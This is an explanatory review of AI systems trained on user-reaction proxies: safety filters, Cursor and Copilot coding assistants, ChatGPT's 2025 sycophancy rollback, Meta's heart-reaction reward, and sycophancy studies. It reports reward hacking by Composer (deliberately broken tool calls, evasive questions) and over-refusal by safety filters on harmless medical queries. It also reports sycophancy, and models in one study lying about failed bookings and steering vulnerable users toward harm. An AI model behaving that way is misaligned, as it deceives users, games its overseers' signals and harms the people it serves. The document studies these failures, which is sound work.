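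The combined score's measured effect on safety depends on the evaluator. Two larger reward and cost models, from the research group that produced the training data, showed clear safety gains at the calibrated λ. GPT-4o mini's ratings were about the same with no penalty, the calibrated penalty or a larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two models. That is plausible, but the two models may also miss the same problems as the models that selected the answers, a question that human ratings could have settled.

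### Safe answers that the filter rejects

A filter that rejected every draft would give the user no help, but it would never cause safety hacking, because returning nothing doesn't count as safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues bound the value lost when a filter rejects safe drafts. Their bound is proportional to the filter's typical error divided by 1 − b, where b is the safety score a draft needs to pass. Raising b from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the bound.

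Generating more drafts reduces this loss, since one wrong rejection matters little if another good draft passes. In the ShieldGemma test, the share of prompts left without an answer fell from 14.2 percent with one draft to 1.3 percent with 256. For a harmful request, however, no answer may be the right result. Extra drafts help much less when the topic itself triggers the filter, because the filter rejects most of them.

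Filters differ greatly in which error they make more often. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on text labelled by a majority vote of three language models. The eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed unsafe text more often than it blocked safe text, and ShieldGemma did the opposite. The most balanced filter for final answers still blocked 14.8 percent of safe answers and missed 10.6 percent of unsafe ones.

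Everyday requests cause far fewer false alarms. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that the same Llama Guard model flagged less than 0.1 percent of material from five largely harmless datasets. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its filter blocked 3.7 to 5.1 percent of harmless real-world text queries. On two benchmarks of harmless requests that look dangerous, they blocked 6 to 15 percent, and a competing filter blocked 22 percent. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) gives a typical example from one of these benchmarks, a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process.

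The burden therefore falls mainly on people whose legitimate questions sound alarming, including many in medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard blocked 6.4 percent of harmless clinical queries, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 percent. The TRACE results would suggest the reverse, so a service should compare filters on its own traffic. Even on high-risk medical prompts, adding the small Llama Guard to a Llama model reduced a measure of safe, clinically helpful responses from 96.2 to 1.3 percent, apparently because a mechanical block replaced the model's own careful replies.

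Tuning a safety filter to maximise user satisfaction is dangerous because users strongly dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 responses each on a scale from 1 to 5. People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when two of the 18 responses were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were. These refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, so reactions to safety refusals may differ.

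Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied safety refusals with 480 people who imagined having a harmless or a harmful motive. Whatever the motive, they reacted best to full answers and worst to flat refusals. Giving general information without usable details more than halved the negative reaction. A selector could pick such a reply from the drafts that pass the filter, but the six reward models in the study often ranked it last. Several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was harmful.

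This reply may be appealing partly because it hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but stays deliberately vague and never says that the system is declining. Someone with a legitimate question might rate it well and only later notice that it left out the part they needed, whereas a plain refusal would have prompted them to look elsewhere at once.

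## Coding assistants that learn from accepted suggestions

Many programmers work in an editor that suggests code as they type. The suggestion appears in grey at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Acceptance is a very plentiful reward proxy because programmers react to almost every suggestion in the course of ordinary work, whereas clicking a thumbs-up button takes extra effort. It is also an early proxy, because the programmer decides before running the code.

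### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor whose autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company behind Cursor trains the model on users' reactions. Unwanted suggestions distract users, so the model has to learn from the reward when to show nothing.

In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

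0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is above zero exactly when p is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 20 percent chance loses 0.05, so the model does better by showing nothing. Any threshold t can be set the same way, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The choice of t also determines how many rejections one acceptance offsets. At 25 percent, it offsets three, whether or not that matches what users gain and lose. The reward Cursor uses in practice also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

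Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model varies its suggestions at random, and training makes those with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Each update is only valid if it uses suggestions from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab has no fixed set of arms, but it still faces the bandit feedback problem. When it shows nothing, Cursor can't observe whether the user would have accepted a suggestion, so a model that makes too few suggestions in some situation collects little evidence that it should make more.

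The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the drop was mainly in rejected ones. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would have made 79 instead, with about 25 accepted and 54 rejected. Fewer rejected suggestions would help users if the interruptions distract them. But the two figures don't measure whether the accepted code worked or stayed in the program, or whether anyone finished sooner. The new model may also have dropped some suggestions that users would have welcomed and offered others that they accepted instead.

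GitHub's Copilot, a competing assistant, shows a similar pattern. GitHub reported that the May 2025 update to the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit cut the number of suggestions shown by 18.8 percent and raised the acceptance rate by 23.2 percent. The November update cut the number shown by 24.5 percent and raised the rate by 26.5 percent. If that rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept, the number of accepted suggestions again stayed the same after the May update and fell by about 4 percent after the November one. Some developers had complained that the feature was too eager, while others wanted it to step in more, so no single threshold for showing suggestions would have suited them all.

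### When a suggestion saves time

An earlier version of Copilot used a separate filter to decide whether to make a suggestion. The programmer Parth Thakkar (thakkarparth007) took the software apart in 2022. In *copilot internals*, he described the filter as a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language, the user's reaction to the previous suggestion and the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket raised the score and a closing one lowered it. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot didn't request a suggestion from the language model. Cursor's developers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They chose instead to train the model to stop writing bad suggestions, because a filter can only withhold them.

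Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where such a threshold should be if the aim is to save time. Let V be the time needed to check a suggestion, L the time spent waiting for it, E the time needed to edit it after accepting, and W the time needed to write the code by hand. If rejecting a suggestion leaves the programmer with the same writing to do as before, showing it saves time on average when

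p > (V + L) / (W − E).

Assuming no waiting time, a suggestion that takes 3 seconds to check and 8 to edit, and replaces 20 seconds of writing, has a threshold of 25 percent. The threshold is 50 percent for a single word that takes 1 second to check, needs no editing and would take 2 seconds to type. It is 15 percent for a function that takes 15 seconds to check and 20 to edit, and would take 120 to write. A fixed threshold of 25 percent would therefore show too many single words and hide some useful functions.

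Mozannar and colleagues could not apply the formula directly because their best model of checking time explained only 13 percent of its variation. Instead, they predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion, using almost 169,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. Their method hides suggestions that the programmer will probably reject, and sometimes makes that decision before the language model has written anything. GitHub later built a minimal version into Copilot.

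In a test on past data, one setting of the method hid 52.9 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3 percent of those. The paper calculates that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5 to 45.6 percent, but the second figure is too high because the paper subtracts 4.6 percent of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6 percent of all suggestions. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The method would hide 529, including 46 of the accepted ones, leaving 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions, or 38 percent. The acceptance rate would still have risen by more than two thirds, but programmers would have lost about one in five of the suggestions they had accepted.

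Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time, so a rejection may only mean that the programmer was busy. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or looking something up. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62 to 84 percent.

Mozannar and colleagues also warn against using acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, because they are concerned that this favours fragments. If each line of a three-line suggestion has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the whole suggestion has only a 51 percent chance. They trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to score every possible opening of the correct solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first token to the complete answer. When the prompt already contained some code, the highest-scoring opening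 was no longer than the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected for display, which may explain part of the bias.

GitHub met the same problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code, and a new model raised that figure by 20 percent. Early in training, the new model instead padded longer suggestions with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them. Counting retained characters might not have revealed the padding, since programmers can easily leave a harmless comment in place.

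### Accepted code and kept code

Let an assistant choose between two styles of suggestion. Users accept style A 40 percent of the time but keep only half of what they accept. They accept style B 30 percent of the time and keep 90 percent of it. Showing each style 1,000 times gives these results:

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 300 |
| Accepted and kept | 200 | 270 |
| Accepted, then removed | 200 | 30 |
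| Average reward under Cursor's simplified formula | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A learner rewarded for acceptance settles on A, while one rewarded for kept code settles on B. Of B's suggestions, 27 percent stay in the program, compared with 20 percent of A's. A also makes users clean up 200 suggestions they had accepted, which may take longer than rejecting them would have.

Software can automatically measure whether an accepted suggestion stays in the code. Thakkar found that Copilot checked for the suggestion after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, and 2, 5 and 10 minutes. It counted the suggestion as still there if word-level changes totaled less than half its length. These checks happen soon enough for online learning but too early to detect a bug that appears the following week.

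Two studies seem to conflict on whether persistence is a better proxy than acceptance. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched about 2,000 survey responses from Copilot users to their usage records. Acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive users felt than any measure of persistence. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate explained about 6 percent of the variation.

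In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead timed 243 participants, mostly students, on short programming tasks. Participants worked with one of several models or with no assistance. The table below shows the results for three models. The times combine people who used autocomplete with people who used a chat window, and the other two columns cover autocomplete only.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Change in time per task | Accepted code persisted |
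|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds | more often |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 9% | +10 seconds | less often |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 5% | −64 seconds | more often |

People without assistance took about 400 seconds per task. The larger CodeLlama ranks last by acceptance, although people using it were much faster than those using the smaller one. Ranking the two by persistence matches the order of their users' speed. The evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were small and neither the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models nor the time the larger one saved compared with no assistance was statistically significant. These results fit with the first study if acceptance mainly reflects how useful people think the suggestions are and persistence is closer to measured benefit. Participants also rated the larger CodeLlama the least helpful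 of the three, and over half of them complained that its autocomplete ignored the context of their work.

Code can also persist because nobody checked it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. Of the code the agents wrote, 59 percent reached a commit, a saved version of the project. The share was 56 percent when developers and agents wrote the committed code together and 65 percent when agents wrote practically all of it. But an automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many new security flaws per line in the code written almost entirely by agents. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. The security results make less scrutiny a serious possibility, although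 the two groups of sessions may also have involved different kinds of tasks.

Over longer periods, whether code persists depends heavily on the file it is in. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed about 649,000 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that programmers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. A file's size and recent changes predicted later modifications better than the code itself did. A reward based on long-term persistence would therefore partly measure how often the file was edited. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code from agents working under human supervision lasted longer than human code, mostly because of Copilot. It found no clear difference for Devin, a more autonomous agent, but had only enough data to detect a very large one.

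### Composer's training on live responses

Cursor has extended live training from autocomplete to Composer, its coding agent. A user might ask Composer to fix a bug across several files, so a single key press can't express the user's reaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a reward based on what users do next, including whether they keep the edits and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up message. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions, updates the model, tests it and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

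Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved. The first two changes are modest, and Cursor gives no starting values or margins of error for them. These two measures are also close to the signals used in training, so they show that Cursor can improve its proxies in live use. A user who gives up without complaining would count as an improvement on the second measure.

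Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores by exploiting outcomes that the reward left out. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could not lower Composer's score. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A simple version of the reward shows why a model could learn to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose a good result scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and a genuine attempt has probability q of a good result. Its expected score is 2q − 1, which is −0.4 when q is 30 percent. Discarding an example with a broken call affects training roughly as if it had scored 0, which is better than −0.4. Each failure made genuine attempts on similar tasks less likely, so other responses, including broken calls,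 became more likely even without being rewarded directly. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a genuine attempt has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of succeeding.

Tab's reward is deliberately zero when it shows no suggestion, because the user hasn't asked for one and may be better off without it. A Composer user, however, has made a request, and a broken call leaves it unfulfilled.

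The second failure was that Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. It did so because part of its reward came from its edits, and a reply that only asks a question contains none. With the same invented scores, a question scores 0, which is higher than an edit's expected score whenever the edit's chance of success is below 50 percent. But answering takes the user time. If the reward deducts 0.2 for that time, Composer should ask only when the chance is below 40 percent. A reward without this deduction will produce needless questions.

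Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and without a change the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, though it has not published the new formula. Penalising every question could cause the opposite problem, an agent that edits code when the user only wanted an answer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test for this kind of over-eager editing.

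Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training because real users are trying to get work done and notice it, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is convincing for broken calls and needless questions, which are easy to see, but less so for code that looks right and stays in the project but contains a security flaw, since neither the user's reaction nor the persistence check would reveal the flaw.

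### Perceived and measured speed

A user's reaction is also a poor guide to value if the user can't tell whether the assistant helped. The research organisation METR tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

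Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated a 20 percent cut. According to the times they recorded for each task, AI had increased their time by 19 percent.

The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and correcting its work. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might help explain why it felt faster. The developers also knew their large, mature projects very well, so an assistant could help them less. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could still speed up work on new or unfamiliar code.

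The trial shows that experienced users can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. If they judge an assistant by how fast it feels, a reward based on their reactions can favour a version that slows them down. However, the trial compared working with and without AI, so it doesn't show the effect of replacing a model with one trained on a different reward.

The 19 percent figure is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported results from a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The new recruits were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without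 AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't say by how much.

METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, suggests that people may still overestimate how much they gain from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project. METR looked closely at seven people who reported very large gains in value. It could examine public work from two of them, and concluded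 that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

By late 2026, coding assistants no longer rely on acceptance alone. GitHub also monitors how many suggested characters users keep, and Cursor trains on users' later reactions as well as their first. But programmers are reading less of the code they keep. In the *SWE-chat* data, agents wrote nearly all the committed code in under 20 percent of sessions in February and in over 50 percent in recent months. Cursor expects agents to work for hours before a user responds, so it would get fewer reactions, each to a finished piece of work. Those reactions could be better informed if users test the work, but if users only glance at it, whether they keep the code will become a weaker signal of its value.

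Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer do not report task times or later defects. An experiment could measure both by randomly giving developers one of two assistants, one trained on whether developers accept suggestions and the other on whether they keep the code. It would also avoid METR's main recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI.

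## Chat assistants that learn from thumbs and emoji reactions

When a user asks a chat assistant how to settle an argument with a sister, neither the user nor the company that runs the assistant can test the advice the way a programmer tests suggested code, by running it. The company can instead collect reactions to each reply, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. These reactions are free and come from people with real questions. But users often react before they have acted on the advice, and they like replies that tell them they are right.

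### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users instead of giving sound advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

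OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the signals' weights or say what the primary signal measures.

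An invented example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless when tested alone. A candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.4 on a reward for pleasing the user. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the second reward has weight w and the primary one has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.7 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.5 + 0.3w.

The candid answer wins as long as w is below one third. Suppose w starts at zero and two separate changes each add 0.2 to it. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.64 to 0.56, but both together put the flattering answer ahead, 0.62 to 0.58.

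Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

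After two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. Problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on thumbs, which it still describes as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

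### An A/B test chooses for everyone

An A/B test is an output selector with two arms, the old version of the model and the new one. Unlike UCB1 or Thompson sampling, it explores for a fixed period and then commits to one arm. If the new version wins, every user gets it for every question. The test may expose few people to a worse model, but an error in its metric affects every later conversation.

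OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the test was not an independent check. Cursor's test of Composer had the same weakness.

An average rating, like an average safety cost, can hide serious harm to a few people. A contextual selector could in principle keep the old version for those people. But it would need a reward that reflects the harm, and a user who is delighted to hear that their reckless plan is brave may well press thumbs-up.

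The problem became clear within two days of the full release, although the A/B test had not revealed it. OpenAI cites early usage, internal signals and user feedback as evidence but doesn't say which was decisive. Written complaints may have helped, because users can describe a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

### Meta's model of the Love reaction

Meta has published a much more detailed account of training on reactions. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to react with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

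Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10 percent of the replies had one. Each example included the reply, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 if the reply had received a heart or 0 if it had not. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate the probability of a heart. When they tested it on later conversations, it scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85 percent of the time.

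Thumbs and emoji reactions lack the paired answers that reward models usually learn from, because each user reacts to a different conversation. To measure how this affects accuracy, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3 percent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the pairs themselves.

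Meta then tested the Love model on ten earlier versions of the assistant, comparing each version's average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in the rate of hearts during A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could predict fairly well which version would earn more hearts before showing it to anyone. But it hadn't trained any of the ten to raise the Love score, so the test couldn't show whether the score would stay accurate under such training.

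For that, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' judgments, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Only the weight on the Love score differed. During training, each model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

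| | No Love reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted Love score rose by 18 percent for the moderate version and 33 percent for the aggressive one. Given the margins of error, these figures are consistent with the increases in hearts. The reward model therefore still predicted reactions reasonably well, and the problem was using reactions as a proxy for user value.

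The 28 percent increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell as the Love weight rose, and both Love-trained versions broke safety rules more often, although the paper's introduction describes the gain in hearts as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent. As with other reward-model scores, the percentages mean little, but the decline is clear. The researchers considered the moderate version a better balance.

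The strangest change was that the model began to overuse goodbyes such as "bye, sending love!" In one comparison, a user greeted the assistant, and the high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

People often leave a heart when a pleasant conversation is ending, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The training rewarded the goodbye as if it had caused the heart. Yet this visible form of reward hacking probably explains little of the increase in hearts. If goodbyes kept their twofold advantage, raising their share of messages from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase hearts by only about 2 percent, compared with the 28 percent observed.

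Most of the rest probably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may well prefer a cheerful assistant, so this isn't necessarily reward hacking. But the Love model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, which means it could teach cheerfulness much better than accuracy.

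Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and choosing a low one. They suggest that a later system could reward a high Love score only when the helpfulness score is also high. A needless goodbye would then not be rewarded, as long as the helpfulness model gave it a low score.

### Who reacts and who stays silent

Hearts on Meta AI are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A user who gets a correct tax calculation may close the app without reacting, and Meta's training data then gives that answer the same 0 as one that made the user leave in disgust. Justified refusals also score badly because users seldom send a heart when their request is refused. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

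Looking at the share of reactions that are positive doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two versions of an assistant each answer 10,000 people. The practical version satisfies more of them, but only 1 percent of its satisfied users press thumbs-up, because most go straight back to what they were doing. For the warm version, 3 percent of satisfied users press thumbs-up. With both versions, 4 percent of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down.

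| | Practical version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 180 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 160 |
| Positive share of reactions | 50% | 53% |

The warm version gets more thumbs-up and a higher share of positive ratings, although it disappoints twice as many people. To correct the ranking, the service would have to find out how the silent users felt, for example by asking a random sample of them.

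This bias also complicates evidence from real ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, that could do any of three things: distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Typical cases included an assistant confirming a user's theory of persecution or writing all of a user's romantic messages. In data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe risk had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline in all three categories.

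Some of those users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them, so their first reaction would have been a poor guide to long-term value. But the risky behaviour may not have caused the approval, since people who seek that kind of conversation may also be quicker to press thumbs-up. Separating these explanations requires randomly assigning people to different assistants.

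### How people rate flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

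Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies about 9 to 15 percent higher. After the live chats, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot were 13 percent more willing to return to it for similar questions. They were also 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

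Making the replies colder and more machine-like did not weaken their effect on people's judgment. Telling people that the replies came from an AI did not weaken the effect either, even though they trusted those replies less than advice they thought a person had written. A warning label therefore seems unlikely to fix the problem.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) instead compared four versions of one model: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up right 82 percent of the time, the default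 version 60 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 9 percent.

In discussions of topics such as a four-day working week, 200 people rated these versions on five-point scales. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the default, and trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. In a separate test with 198 people, another model graded emails written with feedback from each of the four versions as about equal in quality. The accurate version got lower ratings even though its feedback was about as helpful for writing. It is unclear whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it.

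Making a chatbot flatter users more can slightly lower its ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a more sycophantic one and some to none. People found the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less likely to want it again.

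The effect on decisions was also milder than Cheng and colleagues found. About 62 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. The likely reason is that even slanted advice contained useful information. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 percent of the considerations were supportive, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been without advice.

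These results fit together if approval rises steeply between a critical assistant and today's agreeable default, then levels off. A thumbs reward would then do the most harm when a company tries to make its assistant more candid, because the candid version would get lower ratings. The evidence for this pattern is still indirect, because the experiments covered different kinds of decision and none tested how often people would press a real thumbs button. Paid participants also have to answer the rating questions, so their ratings don't have the gaps that occur in a live service when users don't respond.

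Average ratings also hide differences in what users want, and a single thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user valued comfort or good advice. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they would most like to keep talking to. They often said that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users valued validation as emotional support, while others complained that constant praise made the feedback meaningless.

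### When training targets the most receptive users

A model that can tell these users apart could learn to flatter only those who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Most of the experiments started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. In each cycle, the researchers trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

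They chose four situations in which they expected ratings to be misleading:

- Users describe a destructive urge, such as returning to heroin, and rate the assistant highly if it encourages them.
- Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error.
- Users are unsure whether to do something harmful, and give better ratings later if they do it and enjoy it.
- Users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

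Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles in all four settings. The model endorsed drug use, said that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views. In one conversation, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

In a further experiment with the first situation, only 2 percent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model also received a memory of each user with clues to their character. It learned to give the vulnerable 2 percent harmful advice and to treat the others properly. One message came from a man who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the model suggested he explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and told him his wife should be more submissive.

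The group's small size did not protect its members, because the model could use the memory as context to respond differently to them and get high ratings from both groups. Without the memory, the model would have had to treat everyone alike, and advice that pleased 2 percent of users would have lowered its ratings from the other 98 percent.

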